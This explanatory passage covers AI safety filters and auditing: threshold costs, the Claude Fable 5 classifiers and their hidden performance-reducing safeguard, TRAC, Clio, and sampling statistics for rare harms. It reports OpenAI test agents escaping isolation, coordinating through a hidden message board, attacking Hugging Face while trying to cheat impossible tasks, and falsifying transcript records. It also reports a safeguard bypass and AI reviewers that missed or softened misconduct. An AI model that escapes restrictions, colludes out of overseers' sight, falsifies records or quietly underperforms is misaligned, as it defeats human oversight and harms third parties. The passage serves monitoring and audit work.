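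The overall false positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group of users is high. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented service's 10 million daily exchanges are harmless questions about graduate-level chemistry and that the filter blocks 26% of them. The overall rate would still be 0.05%, but the people asking these questions would receive 2,600 of the day's 5,000 wrongful blocks while sending only 0.1% of the traffic.

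A higher threshold for chemistry could help if the filter's scores overstate the probability of harm in that subject. But attackers would then have a reason to disguise their requests as advanced coursework. Before relying on the higher threshold, the company would need to check that the filter still caught these disguised requests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately used a strict filter when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The filter's classifiers screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and users received a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

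The 5% figure is the share of sessions flagged, including those flagged correctly. Comparing it directly with the 0.05% of queries flagged in Anthropic's earlier shadow deployment would be misleading, because a rate per session will be higher than a rate per request. If every session contained 20 requests and flags occurred independently, a session rate of 5% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.26% of requests.

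Anthropic was cautious because the underlying model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. It also expected attackers with money at stake to work hard to get around the filter. In biology, it no longer believed that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it temporarily rerouted most biology and chemistry requests. It said broad safeguards let it release the model sooner.

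Early tests suggested that the filter was hard to bypass. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress toward one in a brief test.

Harmless questions soon triggered the filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later received a normal answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

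#### The hidden intervention

A bigger dispute concerned a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said in its original safety report that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing advanced language models, including work on training systems and specialized chips. According to the passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published on his blog, Fable 5 would not switch to another model for these requests, and users would not be able to see the safeguard.

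The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the restriction to concern that Claude could help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, although Anthropic was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...*, reports that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying Anthropic did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

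According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic hid the safeguard because it believed a hidden one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives, and would be ready sooner. A visible filter has to be more robust, because a user who can see when it triggers can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

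Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", as Understanding AI reports. Others worried that academics could not test the model properly or use it for public-interest research. A researcher who got a poor result on a machine learning task could not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had intervened. People affected by false positives would also have had little reason to report them, making it harder for Anthropic to find its mistakes.

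Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the leading model should not use it for frontier AI work but should let everyone else do so, which he thought would slow the advance of the frontier. His proposal would not address Anthropic's concern about developers with weaker safeguards. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

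Anthropic dropped the secrecy on June 10, the day after the launch, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but flagged requests would now visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and software developers using the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers, so the change, which made mistakes easier to notice, may also have made them more common.

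#### A larger safety margin

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. It found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

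Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still can't get the most dangerous help. It calls this a "safety margin", and used a much larger one for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The invented service shows how a margin can help. Suppose attackers disguise their requests so that every harmful score falls by 1. Recall would fall from 95% to 74% with a threshold of 3.29, but only from 98% to 84% with a threshold of 2.93. However, the lower threshold would block about 12,000 more harmless exchanges every day, even when no one used the disguise.

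#### Later changes

Anthropic has since loosened the filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of this improvement came from a policy change that lets users search for software flaws but not develop ways to exploit them.

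These percentages are reductions from unstated starting points, so they do not give the current false positive rate. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from more accurate classifiers, since a higher threshold or a narrower definition of harm can reduce false positives too. A fair comparison would need recall figures from before and after each change.

### What to do with a flagged exchange

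Blocking is only one possible response to a flag, and the alternatives have different costs:

| Action | Effect on a harmless user | Effect on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no answer | Gets no answer |
| Stop midway | Gets an incomplete answer | May get useful details before the stop |
| Reroute to a weaker model | Gets an answer, possibly a worse one | Gets whatever help the weaker model gives |
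| Ask for verification | Waits, and may not qualify | Must pass or evade the check |
| Release and queue for review | Gets the full answer, but a reviewer may read it | Gets the full answer before anyone reviews it |

The cost rule still works if B becomes the harm from taking the action against a harmless user and R becomes the harm the action prevents. A service can therefore use different thresholds for different actions.

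Refusing is the simplest choice when even a weak model's answer would be dangerous. Stopping midway limits the harm when a problem appears only after the answer has begun, but it can leave a user who meant no harm with half a computer program. Giving a reason at least tells the user that the filter ended the answer, rather than a technical fault.

Rerouting can justify a lower threshold because wrongly rerouting a harmless exchange is less disruptive than refusing it. If it is a tenth as harmful in the invented service, and the weaker model can't help with the harmful requests, the best threshold falls from 3.29 to about 2.82. The service would then reroute about 24,000 harmless exchanges a day instead of blocking 5,000, and about 2 harmful requests would get past the filter instead of 5. If the weaker model could help with many of the harmful requests, rerouting would prevent less harm and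 the threshold should be higher.

Rerouting does not suit a company that has tested its product with one model and does not want answers from another. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, according to its system card, but its standard interface for developers blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can turn on automatic rerouting.

Verifying users changes how likely a request is to be harmful, rather than how serious a mistake would be. If vetted users of the invented service were only a hundredth as likely to send harmful requests, and their scores followed the same two curves, the threshold for them could rise to about 4.22, which would cut their false positive rate by a factor of about 40. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned a program to remove its biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones.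 Programs like this can exclude students and independent researchers, and attackers may steal or borrow an approved account.

Verification can also be too slow to use during a conversation. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Releasing an exchange and queuing it for review avoids interrupting harmless users, but the service must keep records and pay reviewers. If the invented service reviewed released exchanges that scored between 2.93 and 3.29, reviewers would read about 12,000 more exchanges a day and find about 3 harmful ones. Anthropic began requiring that Fable 5 traffic be retained for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. Some businesses cannot accept that loss of privacy. Anthropic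 later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention while it prepared a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

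## Auditing outputs after release

Reviewing an exchange after release works only if the service has kept a usable record and someone reads the right part of it. A company has to plan for both before anything goes wrong.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a question and a written policy. "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague, because two careful reviewers could read the same log and disagree. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a rule that reviewers can check: a financial assistant must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization.

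The company then decides what to log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a web page containing an attacker's hidden instruction to make a payment. If the log contained only the user's request and the final summary, an auditor could not explain the payment. The paper therefore recommends also logging the text the system retrieves, its source and what the system's tools return.

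Next, the auditors choose what to read. A random sample of 1,000 released exchanges from the invented service would almost certainly include none of the day's 5 harmful ones. Auditors who want to find harm therefore look first at exchanges that scored just below the threshold, users' complaints and accounts with earlier flags. This targeted search cannot be used to estimate how common harm is. The next section describes the sampling methods needed for that.

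Reviewers then label each exchange under the policy. They may be people or a *judge*, a language model used to label outputs as harmful or harmless. Hiding the filter's verdict from them is safer, since they may otherwise just agree with it. If two reviewers disagree, a third can decide. Repeated disagreement about the same kind of case usually means the policy is unclear, so the company should rewrite it and have the affected exchanges relabelled.

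Finally, the company acts on the findings, for example by suspending an account, and records the result. The record should include the search terms, the number of exchanges read, the policy version and any gaps in the logs. Without these details, nobody can tell whether auditors who found nothing were searching in the right place.

### Four kinds of audit

A continuous scan runs software over every log soon after the event, as OpenAI does when monitoring its internal coding agents. It can find problems quickly, but only those its designers built it to recognize.

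A periodic sample covers less traffic than a continuous scan but allows a more careful reading. A company might have specialists read several hundred exchanges each month, partly to check whether the scan is missing anything. Sampling works well for finding common problems, such as a chatbot that often gives wrong refund information, but it often misses very rare ones.

After an incident, investigators start from a known harm and work backward through the logs. They know roughly which accounts and dates matter, so they can read far more about each one. They may have to widen the search if the first records point to other accounts.

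People outside the company can do any of these audits. They have less reason to play down what they find, but they usually depend on the company for the data and for permission to publish.

### Patterns across exchanges

A filter that checks each exchange separately doesn't take an account's earlier attempts into consideration. Suppose someone using the invented service rewords a forbidden request 50 times in a day, and five of those attempts score between 2.93 and 3.29, just below the threshold. Only about 0.17% of harmless exchanges score 2.93 or higher. If scores were independent, the chance of at least five of 50 harmless exchanges scoring that high would be about 1 in 36 million.

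However, scores from one account are not independent. A chemistry student may ask high-scoring questions all evening, so repeated high scores are a good reason to read the account's exchanges but not enough reason to suspend it.

Auditors can also reconstruct a task that a user has split over several sessions, for example by asking separately about a piece of equipment, a supplier and a failed experiment. If the user used several accounts, auditors need a way to link them.

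Bias may be visible only across many outputs. Suppose the invented service suggests an average starting salary of $70,000 to men and $66,000 to women with the same experience. Each answer could be reasonable on its own, so a filter would not block it. An auditor could find the difference by comparing averages, but would need to know or infer each user's sex, which is sensitive information. The auditor could avoid this by sending the service test questions that differ only in the user's name.

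### Checking an agent's actions with TRAC

For an AI agent, the order of actions can matter more than any single action. For example, an agent should ship a product only after the customer has paid. Alamdari and colleagues developed a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) to check such rules.

Their definitions of monitoring and auditing both rest on an *assessment property*. This is a function, f, that takes the sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns a verdict, such as "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". A *monitor* is a program that computes f, normally while the system is running. A *log auditor* takes a recorded sequence of input-output pairs, p₁ to pₙ, and returns the verdict at every point:

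f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The auditor can therefore identify the step at which the agent broke a rule.

TRAC splits the work between two programs. A language model labels each step by answering simple factual questions, such as whether the customer has paid. A conventional program then applies the rule, which someone has written in *linear temporal logic*, a notation that adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The shipping rule becomes:

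(not shipped) until paid

After each step, the program rewrites the rule to state what must still happen, a technique called *progression*. If the agent has not shipped and the customer has not paid, the rule stays the same. If the customer pays first, the rule becomes "true" and the verdict is "satisfied". If the agent ships first, the rule becomes "false" and the verdict is "violated". TRAC saves the steps that changed the rule, so a human auditor can check the verdict without reading the whole log. One version resets the rule after each verdict and can count repeated violations.

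The researchers prove that, if every label is correct, TRAC never reports a violation that later events could undo. However, it can leave some cases undecided. For example, under their definitions, no finite log can violate the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, because the company could still pay tomorrow. To catch unpaid invoices, the company would have to add a deadline. One rule in the researchers' experiments has such a deadline. It allows an agent in a cooking game to pick up a knife only if the agent cuts something within the next four steps.

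#### How well it worked

The researchers tested TRAC on logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out a simple science task in simulated environments. They compared it with judges that read the whole log and the rules in plain English. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

TRAC did better than the judges, and even with a small model as its labeller it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled mainly to track the order of events rather than to recognize them.

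In a second experiment, the researchers tested this directly by giving models long lists of random events and asking whether one event had occurred at some point after another. The smaller models began to do worse when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and with longer gaps their answers were close to guesses. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they also got worse when the rule allowed many alternative sequences.

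The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because the researchers obtained the correct answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule differently from the formula therefore lost points. The models they list, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so newer judges may do better.

TRAC's labels for the package deliveries were only 77% to 79% accurate, whichever model produced them, compared with 98% or 99% in the science task. The proof that TRAC's verdicts are sound does not apply when labels are wrong. Companies would also have to turn their policies into formulas, which the researchers did by hand for two of the three environments. This is practical for a rule like "get approval before paying" but much harder for one like "treat customers fairly".

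TRAC can also work as a runtime filter. One version generates several continuations and estimates the risk that the agent will break a rule within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it can choose a different output, remind the agent of the rule or switch to a more cautious model. Every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these methods, without a significant loss in task performance.

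### Finding unexpected misuse with Clio

TRAC needs a rule to check, so it cannot help with misuse that nobody has thought of. Anthropic looks for this by grouping similar conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how its system works:

1. A language model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
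2. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups summaries whose embeddings are close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The system arranges thousands of narrow groups under a few dozen broad ones, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a specific kind of spam.

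Clio also protects privacy by discarding groups with too few accounts or conversations and by using a model to remove any group whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category. Anthropic also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the hypothetical service could process a full day's traffic for about $4,900.

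Anthropic removes some of these privacy protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorized employees trace results back to individual accounts. The company needs these changes to suspend anyone, but Clio's privacy test results therefore do not apply to these investigations.

One safety search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Another search found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not suspend accounts automatically based on a Clio group, because a group can include innocent users.

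Anthropic also used Clio to audit its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 out of a possible 1. The groups where the measures disagreed were more useful because they showed where the classifiers might be wrong.

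The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés, harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

Clio is poorly suited to finding rare harms because, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, a single case of extreme misuse does not form a group. The 5 harmful exchanges that the invented service releases each day could concern five different subjects and go unnoticed in five large groups of otherwise harmless exchanges.

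### Slow detection in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and left messages for one another in a shared software system.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on the message board on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. They had the shared system rebuilt, which also erased the messages. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

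The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, a week after it ended.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognize this behavior.

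The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Another case took longer to come to light. An Australian Medicare portal was accessed on June 18. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on September 10, 12 weeks after it happened.

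### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. The three researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

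The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written in their reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The transcripts also helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found their answers, and they attacked mainly to learn more about how that system worked. This motive would have been much harder to establish from a log of the agents' actions alone.

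OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set was too narrow because the search would tend to miss agents that used the board but did not attack anyone. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for use of the board.

To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the records covered only a little over 90% of it because parts of many transcripts were missing.

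Agents had also falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. It found no successful attempt to edit or delete past logs, but could not rule one out.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. One of these AI reviewers overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators had another AI reviewer check that case, its response was that the earlier review might have made the behavior sound too concerning.

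GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reviewer because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The investigation's agreed scope excluded the important questions of how training had produced the behavior, whether similar incidents had happened before and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, in choosing some of the wording, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

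### How long logs last and who can read them

Auditors cannot review an exchange that the service never stored or has already deleted. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for at least 30 days. It stated at launch that it would then delete them automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required it to keep them longer.

If records are deleted after 30 days, an investigation has to begin before then. OpenAI learned of the June 18 Medicare access at least 44 days later, and its July 19 security alert came 68 days after the agents' first message. Anthropic's rule did not cover these incidents, but a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest records in both cases. It could also erase the early records of a weapons project that someone spread over several months.

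Keeping logs longer means holding more private information about people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented service, 30 days of logs would contain 300 million exchanges, including only about 150 harmful ones that the filter had missed.

Many businesses use *zero data retention*, which means the AI company does not keep their prompts and outputs. A filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but the company has nothing to audit later. Anthropic did not offer this option for Fable 5 at launch, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the new retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic promised to log every time a person accesses the stored data.

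Customers objected, and Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in less than three months. Its replacement system keeps the records in storage the customer controls. Anthropic says this system offers the same privacy as zero retention and still prevents misuse, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system that monitors for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Both approaches could make later investigations harder, because Anthropic would need access to the customer's storage and OpenAI would have no original text to read.

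The European Union's AI Act sets a longer minimum retention period for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyze data on how the system performs in use, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*. Under a 2026 amendment, the high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Most ordinary chatbot conversations fall outside the high-risk category.

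Outside auditors may need more than logs. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR read the transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

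## Measuring accuracy when harmful outputs are rare

A company can calculate its filter's flag rate from its logs and estimate the filter's precision by having reviewers label some of the flagged exchanges. If reviewers at the invented service labelled 1,000 flagged exchanges chosen at random, they would find about 19 harmful ones. The company could then be fairly confident that the filter's precision was between 1.2% and 2.9%.

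Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because it depends on the harmful exchanges that the filter missed. In the hypothetical service, the filter misses 5 of these a day among nearly 10 million released outputs, and nothing in the log marks them as harmful.

### Why reviewing flagged exchanges is not enough

Suppose reviewers read only the 5,095 exchanges that a filter flagged in a day and find that 95 are harmful. The filter's recall on the exchanges they labelled is 100%, because it flagged all 95. They would get the same result even if the filter had missed half of that day's harmful exchanges.

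Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors often give a definitive test only to patients with a positive screening result, so the patients the screening missed never enter the statistics. The bias also distorts the false positive rate, which appears to be 100% instead of 0.05% because every harmless exchange the reviewers read was one the filter had flagged.

The flag rate would not reveal a loss of recall either. If the filter's recall fell from 95% to 50%, its flags would fall from about 5,095 a day to 5,050, a drop smaller than the normal daily variation. Reviewers would find 50 harmful exchanges a day instead of 95, but the company could not tell whether the filter had become worse or users had sent fewer harmful requests.

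In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations. People who read all 100 confirmed 23 defects, none of which would have been found by reviewing only flagged conversations. The defects were problems such as mishandled orders, not dangerous content, and the sample was small.

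In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. Auditors who can search a classifier's raw scores and comments, as well as its verdicts, may therefore find problems that the verdicts omit.

### What a random sample can show

Reviewers could avoid verification bias by reading a random sample of released outputs. In a sample of 10,000 from the invented service, the expected number of harmful outputs is 0.005, so reviewers would almost certainly find none.

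The *rule of three* gives the most that they could conclude from this. If a share r of released outputs is harmful, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is the solution to:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

If a sample of 10,000 released outputs contains no harmful ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 released outputs are harmful. That still allows up to 3,000 harmful outputs a day, when the true number is 5. At 3,000, the filter's recall would be only about 3%, so the sample is consistent with a recall of anything from 3% to 100%.

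Reading more outputs improves the estimate only slowly. To show that the filter released no more than 5 harmful outputs a day, the reviewers would need to read 6 million outputs and find none that were harmful, but a sample that large would probably contain about 3. They would have to read about 50 million outputs, or five days of traffic, to find 25 misses, which is enough for a rough estimate.

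### Sampling just below the threshold

Reviewers can find misses much faster by concentrating on outputs the filter almost blocked. In the invented service, about 50,000 outputs a day score between 2.54 and 3.29, just below the threshold. Under the two-curve model of the scores, these outputs include about 4.2 of the day's 5 misses.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these outputs a day, along with a random 1,000 of those that score lower:

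| Score | Released per day | Harmful outputs among them | Read per day | Misses found per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.54 to 3.29 | about 50,000 | about 4.2 | 10,000 | about 25 |
| Below 2.54 | about 9,945,000 | about 0.8 | 1,000 | about 0.003 |

This is *score-stratified sampling*. The reviewers cannot simply add up the misses they find, because they are far more likely to read some outputs than others. They have to weight each miss by the inverse of the probability that they would read it:

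estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the harmful outputs found

Here π is the probability that reviewers read a particular output. A harmful output adds 1/π to the sum with probability π, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1, so on average the sum equals the true number of misses. This is true however inaccurate the filter is, provided that reviewers label correctly and every released output has some chance of being read.

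Reviewers read one in five of the outputs just below the threshold, so each miss they find counts as 5. Finding 25 in a month implies 125 misses, or about 4.2 a day. Allowing for chance, the true number of misses in this range of scores is probably between 2.7 and 6.2 a day. If there were no other misses, recall would be between 94% and 97%.

#### Why the random sample must continue

That estimate covers only harmful outputs that score above 2.54. For lower scores, the company reads 30,000 randomly chosen outputs a month and has found none harmful. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 1,000 missed harmful outputs a day.

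Sampling just below the threshold relies on the filter's own scores, so it works poorly when those scores are badly wrong. Suppose attackers disguise harmful exchanges so that they score like ordinary ones, and get 2,000 a day past the filter. Only about 10 of those 2,000 would score between 2.54 and 3.29. The reviewers would find about 85 misses a month in that range instead of 25, and would estimate that the filter was missing 14 a day, even though its true recall had fallen below 5%.

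The random sample of lower-scoring outputs would contain about 6 of the disguised exchanges a month. Reviewers read one in 10,000 of these outputs, so each exchange they find represents about 10,000, and the estimate of missed outputs would rise to about 2,000 a day. The sample can therefore reveal a failure this large, although it is too small to measure the filter's usual 5 misses a day.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. Reviewers would read 300,000 outputs just below the threshold each month. If they wrongly labelled one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, they would report about 300 harmless outputs as misses, along with the 25 real misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported miss. In one batch of conversations from the coffee-ordering agent, an initial review raised 147 suspected defects, but a second check designed to refute them confirmed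 only 85.

The larger problem is cost. At one minute per output, reading 10,000 outputs would take about 167 hours of work every day.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge can label far more outputs than people can, but the share that it flags is not the prevalence. It misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones:

judge's flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

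Solving this for prevalence gives the *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

prevalence = (judge's flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Many papers write the correction in terms of *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that a check correctly leaves unflagged, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction makes sense only if the judge does better than random guessing. This means its recall must be higher than its false positive rate.

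Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and it flags 1.05% of outputs. The corrected prevalence is:

(1.05% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) ≈ 0.06%

If the specificity were 99.05% instead, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of about 0.11%, and at 98.95% it would imply a prevalence of zero. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero. To measure specificity that precisely, the company would need people to confirm that about 150,000 test outputs were harmless.

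*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the company had measured the specificity above on 10,000 harmless outputs and knew everything else exactly, the interval for prevalence would still run from zero to nearly 0.3%.

The paper's variance formula also shows how to divide a limited number of human labels. When harm is this rare, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most of the labels should go to harmless outputs. For the judge above, the best division is about 590 harmless outputs for each harmful one. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which uses the judge's flag rate in place of prevalence. Here the flag rate is nearly 20 times the prevalence, so the simpler rule gives a ratio of only about 30 to 1.

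A company may get a more precise estimate without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using the same number of labels to estimate the result directly. By their formula, the judge above would give a more precise estimate only if the prevalence exceeded about 1.4%. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

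#### Changes in the judge's error rates

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on live traffic as on the labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this limitation. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming that the rates held for all of them.

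With only 3 false positives in 94 pairs, the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. A rate in that range may be acceptable if a large share of the pairs are similar, but it would be too high to be useful for a harm that affects one output in 1,000.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw labels showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49 points).

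This happened because the judge graded Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding its recall and specificity and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1. The judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. This score is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a low value magnifies any error in the numerator.

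Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ranged from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A company that replaces its model but keeps using the judge's old error rates could be misled in the same way.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a different correction, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. It doesn't estimate the judge's recall and specificity. People label a small random sample of the outputs, and the company uses the average difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the judge's result on the full set:

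estimate = judge's flag rate on all outputs − average of (judge's label − human label) on the sample

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, which is close to 0 if the judge is uninformative:

estimate = human flag rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all outputs − judge's flag rate on the sample)

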